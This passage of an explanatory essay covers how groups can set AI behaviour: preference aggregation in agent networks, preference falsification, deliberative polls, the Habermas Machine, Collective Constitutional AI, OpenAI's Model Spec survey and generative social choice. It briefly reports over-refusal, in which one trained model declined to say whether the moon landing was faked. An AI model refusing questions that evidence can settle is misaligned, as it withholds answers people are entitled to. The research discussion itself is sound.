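In one example, an agent with a quarter of the network's influence prefers answer A to answer B by 6 points. The other two agents, who share the remaining three quarters, each prefer B by 1 point. If the agents judge answers against a fixed outside standard, the strength of their preferences counts. A then gets 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, against 0.75 for B, and all three agents settle on A.

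If they instead judge answers against what their neighbours currently favour, only each agent's probability of preferring one answer to the other matters. The first agent can at most prefer A every time, which is 50 percentage points above an even chance, so it adds at most 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, towards A. The other two prefer B 73% of the time, 23 points above even, which adds 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, towards B, so all three settle on B.

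The agents have the same values in both cases, and only a technical choice about their training differs. Each agent's weight also depends on how much attention it receives from others, directly and indirectly, and on how strongly its training keeps it close to its neighbours. Vojnović shows that one well-placed agent can decide the outcome in a very large network. Feedback may eventually expose such an agent's faulty estimates, but the group may have no test that would expose its unusual values.

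### When people misstate their values

Every rule so far depends on people saying what they really want. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misstating one's preferences because of social pressure. Unlike raters who lie to get the result they want, people who falsify their preferences for fear of what others will think may help bring about a result they don't want.

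No voting rule can correct for people misstating their values. Suppose there are two six-member panels, and everyone on both publicly supports refusing. On one panel they all mean it, while on the other, four members privately prefer warnings. Both panels cast the same six votes, so any rule based on those votes gives both the same result. Asking for rankings or scores instead doesn't help, since people can misstate those too.

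Kuran also argued that falsification reinforces itself, because each person who hides a view makes others who share it feel more alone, so they hide it too. An apparent consensus can then last for years and collapse suddenly once a few people speak out. In a dense network, where everyone sees everyone's public position, both the silence and the collapse could spread quickly.

To learn what its members really think, a group has to change how it asks them. A secret ballot can help if members trust it. In a large group, an organiser can also ask each person to toss a coin in private, answer yes if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully. A yes then doesn't prove that the person agrees. If 70% of the group answer yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 20% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of that half, and of the group as a whole, really agree. This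 doesn't work for six people, because the share of heads could easily be far from half. Neither method can recover a view that someone has already abandoned under pressure, as AI agents sometimes did in experiments on withheld dissent.

### How far deliberation can help

Discussion may make a group's preferences easier to combine even if people still disagree, as long as they agree on what they are disagreeing about. List and colleagues tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. In these weekend events, a random sample of people read balanced briefing papers, discuss an issue in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts.

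For each issue, the researchers found the ordering of the options along which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences, and measured that share. It rose by an average of 10 percentage points after deliberation. The rise was 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs, and 12 points on moderately prominent ones.

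Participants didn't generally become more likely to share a first choice, so agreement alone doesn't explain the added structure. The structure also increased more among the half who knew most about the issue afterwards (15 points) than among the other half (5 points). This suggests that learning contributed, although the better-informed half may have differed in other ways.

But on the three most prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, there was no overall gain. The better-informed half gained 8 points, while the other half lost 11. The chatbot panel's members may be more like these participants, since people often already have firm views about drugs and children. A group chat also lacks the balanced briefings and trained moderators of a Deliberative Poll. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports simulations in which rational discussion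 tended to produce preferences with several options tied at the top, which people can reach without agreeing on what the issue is about.

A group can also lose a good objection when it gains structure. The panel's cycle exists because the charity worker thinks general warnings are worse than either refusing or advising. The panel could test whether such warnings give people false confidence. If they don't, the charity worker has a good reason to rank warnings second, and the cycle disappears. It would also disappear if an AI facilitator kept describing the choice as between strict and permissive policies until the charity worker gave in. The panel would then have a clear winner, but might never learn whether its warnings put people in danger.

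## What happens when groups decide how AI should behave

The panel's six members would decide for everyone who uses the chatbot, most of whom will never attend a meeting. Researchers and AI companies have tried to gather values from hundreds or thousands of people and turn them into something a developer can use, such as a joint statement or a list of rules. In most of these exercises, people write or vote alone and software combines the results, so participants are much more loosely linked than the panel's members.

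### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of language models that mediates between people who disagree. The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part, typically in groups of five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

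1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system does this several times, and the members rank the winning drafts themselves.
5. Members privately criticise the draft that comes out on top.
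6. The system writes new statements that take account of the critiques. Members rank these too, then choose between the best early statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule is subject to Arrow's theorem, but it prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting its vote. Members never see each other's opinions, so the group is a star network with the AI system at its centre.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, trained one randomly chosen member of each to mediate, and promised that person a bonus for popular statements. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, though a professional mediator might have done better. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the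 AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. In three large samples, members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them only some of the time. Members ranked statements higher when the system had used their critiques.

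### How views moved

Members also rated their own positions before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side minus the percentage on the minority side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points (80% minus 20%). Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one member switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one member switching in one of every five groups.

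Members of the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. From the wording of the statements, the researchers estimated that the first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave them 0.36. They suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it more and the revision moves towards the minority's view. The estimate measures how far a text leans for or against a proposal, but can't show whether it includes the minority's reasons.

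On balance, the members' own views moved towards the majority. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can therefore give a minority more than its share of the text while the minority shrinks. People rated their positions privately, so they had little reason to hide dissent, but the ratings don't show whether they found the other side's reasons convincing or just learned that they were outnumbered. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority didn't move further towards it, which counts against mere repetition as the cause.

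The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. In three one-hour sessions, separate groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. There was some evidence that groups moved in a common direction on five of the nine questions, but it was marginal for three of them.

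Separate groups could shift their views in the same direction because the same arguments persuaded people everywhere, or because one AI system wrote every group's statements. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups shifted more when the system's statements favored one side more strongly, and found no significant relationship. But they had only nine questions, so they could have missed a modest effect.

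### What carries over from British politics to AI

The experiments are informative about AI's goals because people disagree about prisons in the same way that they disagree about how an AI should handle dosing advice. In both cases their values conflict and there is no established answer to check against. Drafting, ranking and criticising could work much the same way for both.

A bigger difference is that people know less about how AI works. Most British adults have some experience of wages and taxes, but many have little idea what a chatbot does when it refuses a question or how its developers could change that. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and the online assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include. If most of a group wrongly believes that people give up when a chatbot refuses them, the group's statement will probably rest on the same mistake.

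Deciding who belongs in the group is also harder. A British assembly can represent the people who will live under a British law, but a chatbot's users may live anywhere. A company whose AI system mediates a discussion of chatbot rules may also have a commercial interest in the result, whereas Google DeepMind had no obvious commercial interest in the UK's voting age.

### Rules for a chatbot, written by the public

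An earlier project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), asked the public about AI directly and trained a model on the answers. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran it in 2023. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares possible responses against a list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for its Claude models, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

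Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The 1,002 participants roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. The organisers kept 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants contributed, after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals they considered irrelevant.

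Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The effect is to favour statements that both groups accept:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
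| B | 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 |

These two invented statements have the same overall support, but only A would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The organisers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because the scoring lets either group block a principle that the other likes. But it gives them only the power to block. A principle that matters greatly to the smaller group fails if the larger group is indifferent to it, and a minority too small or scattered for the software to detect can't block anything.

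About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also described what the AI should do, rather than what it should avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. It was also more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.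 But the public model refused questions of political opinion more often.

These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The public's principles also weren't ranked, so the model had to settle conflicts between them. This is a serious gap for the chatbot panel, whose members disagree about what a chatbot should do when it can't be honest, helpful and careful with children all at once, though they could easily agree that it should be all three.

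The public chose among the statements, and the researchers decided nearly everything else, including how to group participants and how many ideas to keep. The model they trained was an experiment. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with a new one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as meant to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, points out that the document explicitly names Anthropic as the one who decides.

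### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choice. They did not have to read the Spec, which avoids the problem of people approving a principle without seeing what follows from it.

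To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If this counts pairs of answers, as comparisons of rankings often do, guessing would score 50%. The figure also depends on how well the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

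The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In one, an AI system looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the amendments. The researcher, but not the automated method, picked up that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

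OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and accepted some of them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more content tailored to particular people, but it refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed a decision on that.

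A review of this kind is reasonable, because a person who ranks four answers to one request sees no harm in a persuasive letter to one voter and has no reason to think about millions of such letters. But OpenAI never raised this concern with the participants to see whether it changed their minds, and it didn't check the final proposals with them. The exercise therefore records people's first reactions to particular answers and the company's judgment about risk, but not what the public would have concluded after considering both.

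### Several statements in place of one

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead have a language model write a small set of statements, so that every sizeable subgroup with a shared view gets one that fits it. These statements may contradict each other.

Suppose the company consults 100 people about its drug policy and wants five statements. Each statement should then speak for 20 people. If 60 want the chatbot to refuse, 20 want general warnings and 20 want advice on doses, three statements should favour refusing and one each should favour the other policies. The process works as follows:

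1. The model looks for the statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible.
2. The process assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result meets a condition they call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate their assigned statements below some level and all rate the same other statement at or above it.

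Suppose there were 20 such people, who would all give some missing statement a 5 but give their own statements less than 5. When the process first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the missing statement, which at least 20 people would have rated 5 or higher. It instead chose a statement that scored at least as well with its own 20 people, so the person it set aside must have rated that statement 5 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

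The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of. But its protection for minorities is limited. A group of 15 out of 100 isn't guaranteed a statement, and for a group of 20, the guarantee is met as long as one member is satisfied. The guarantee also assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) relax that last assumption in *Generative Social Choice*. They prove that a version of the process still gives approximate representation when the model makes mistakes. The guarantee weakens gradually as the mistakes get bigger, so a group may have to be somewhat larger, or more dissatisfied, before it has a valid complaint. Their process also works within a word limit, so a view held by nine people in ten gets nine tenths of the text. They tested it with GPT-4o on four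 collections of opinions, which came from drug reviews and a discussion of how to improve a city. On all four, it produced more satisfying and more proportional sets of statements than four simpler methods.

In the first test with people, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and produced five statements from the answers. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that best fitted the ratings. Of the 100, 75 said that their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

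This was an easy test, because people largely agreed. Four of the five statements called for privacy and user control, and 72 of the original participants had raised at least one of those themes. In August 2024, the researchers tried a much more divisive topic, abortion, and compared their process with simply giving GPT-4o all the opinions and asking for five statements:

| Ratings by 100 new participants | Full process | GPT-4o asked directly |
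|---|---|---|
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

The full process produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but favoured legal access in cases of special hardship. The process did only slightly better than the direct request. Its main advantage is that people can check why each statement was included and how many people it represents.

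A set of statements preserves disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A company could use the set to design several versions of a chatbot for people with different preferences, and OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a possibility for future work. Separate versions would suit questions of tone or personalisation, but they wouldn't settle whether a 15-year-old can get dosing advice, because the parent objects to anyone's chatbot giving it. The panel would still have to choose one policy, though it would know which objections it was overruling.

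### When smooth wording hides a conflict

Suppose an AI mediator offers the panel this statement: "The chatbot should put people's safety first and treat them with respect." The parent takes it to mean that the chatbot should refuse, and the charity worker that it should explain which doses kill. Both may rank the statement first even though they disagree about what the chatbot should do, which is what matters to the developers.

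*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards it. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what a system maximises, what it learns from and how it combines opinions already means taking a view of what deliberation is for.

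Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still differ. This is a good answer for a citizens' assembly that reports to a parliament, because the parliament can read about the disagreement and decide for itself. It is weaker when a developer trains a model on the statement, because the model will have to do something in each case the statement leaves open.

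The panel could test for false agreement fairly easily. After everyone had endorsed a statement, each member would privately say what the chatbot should do in ten specific conversations. If their answers differed as much as before, they had agreed only on the wording. OpenAI's method already includes this check because people rank actual answers, but this makes it harder to work out which general rule they want.

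### Whether models read minorities correctly

All of these systems rely on a model to interpret what people wrote. In the abortion study, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. These figures are averages over all participants, so they could hide worse predictions for people with unusual views. That would fit with the test on opinions about tariffs and AI, in which every model summarised minority opinions less well than the rest.

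The Habermas Machine has a partial safeguard: people rank the finished statements themselves and can criticise the winner. But they see only the drafts that do well enough in the simulated election. If the system wrongly predicts that the minority will dislike a draft, that draft may be eliminated before anyone in the minority has seen it. People can restore the missing point through a critique, but only if they notice it is missing.

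Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the voting rule is a separate part of the system, which organisers can inspect and change, for example to give a minority more weight. They also want tools that continuously check whether the models are treating participants fairly. A simpler check is to show people the rankings the system predicted for them and let them correct mistakes. This would take minutes in a group of six. A large exercise could do it for a random sample of participants and report how often the predictions were wrong for each side.

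### Who sets the questions

Organisers can shape the outcome without changing any votes. OpenAI selected the requests that people judged. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data, but this excluded some of the people whom AI will affect. They also removed the proposal that "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. That was sensible given what a constitution could achieve in 2023, but it meant that participants didn't decide a question that matters much more for AI agents that can send messages.

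Both organisations published their data, so outsiders can look for bias in what they did. Huang and colleagues add that their 21 example statements probably made little difference among 275. But publishing the data doesn't help with questions the organiser never asked, such as whether the company should release the model at all. OpenAI chooses the questions in its survey and can decline the answers, so *Our approach to the Model Spec* is too generous in presenting collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

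Some people want citizens, rather than developers, to set the agenda. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI aims to put citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. An independent assembly could ask questions that a company might avoid, but companies wouldn't have to follow its answers unless a law or prior agreement required them to.

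Snohomish County in Washington State asked residents how its government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Together they spent over 1,000 hours on the task, or about 25 hours each. They weren't asked what goals an AI system should have, but they had time to learn about bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres before they voted.

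### Answering alone or talking it over

The exercises differ in how much participants learn from each other, and in who has the last word:

| Exercise | What participants get from each other | Result | Who decides whether to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Group statements written by AI | One statement | Nobody, as it was an experiment |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Short proposals to vote on | A list of principles | The researchers |
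| OpenAI's survey | Nothing | Proposed changes to the Spec | OpenAI |
| Generative social choice | Nothing | Several statements | Nobody, as it was an experiment |
| Snohomish County | Live discussion over three weekends | Recommendations | The county |

Answering a survey alone protects people from dominant speakers and pressure to conform, but it also means they can't question each other. If only one of a thousand respondents, a charity worker, knows that people turn to worse sources when an AI refuses to help them, that fact will affect only one answer. In a discussion, it might change the other 999 people's minds, although groups often fail to use facts that only one member knows.

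Live discussion may also have value that better statements can't replace. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation gives up the chance to build relationships. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and come back. This would let many more people take part, but a representative that changes its position hasn't persuaded the person it speaks for. The representatives' agreement would be worth little until the people they represent had read the reasons and accepted them.

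None of these exercises varied the density of the network while asking people the same question about AI's goals. The closest comparison comes from the Habermas Machine study, in which the members of 75 other groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. These groups were complete networks, while the mediated ones were stars. Agreement rose in the mediated groups and stayed the same in the others. But people in the unmediated groups couldn't reply to one another and wrote no critiques, so this wasn't a test of live discussion. The comparison also measured only whether people agreed, not how well they judged.

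A proper test would give several hundred people the same briefing and question, such as when a chatbot should give dosing advice. Researchers would randomly assign them to answer alone, talk in small separate groups, talk in small groups with a few links between them, or talk in one fully connected network. In each condition, some additional relevant facts would go to only one or two people. Everyone would privately state their factual beliefs and preferred policy before the discussion, right after it and a month later. Researchers could then see which network spread the facts best, whose changes of mind lasted, and whether people who ended up in the minority could still find their reasons in the group's result.
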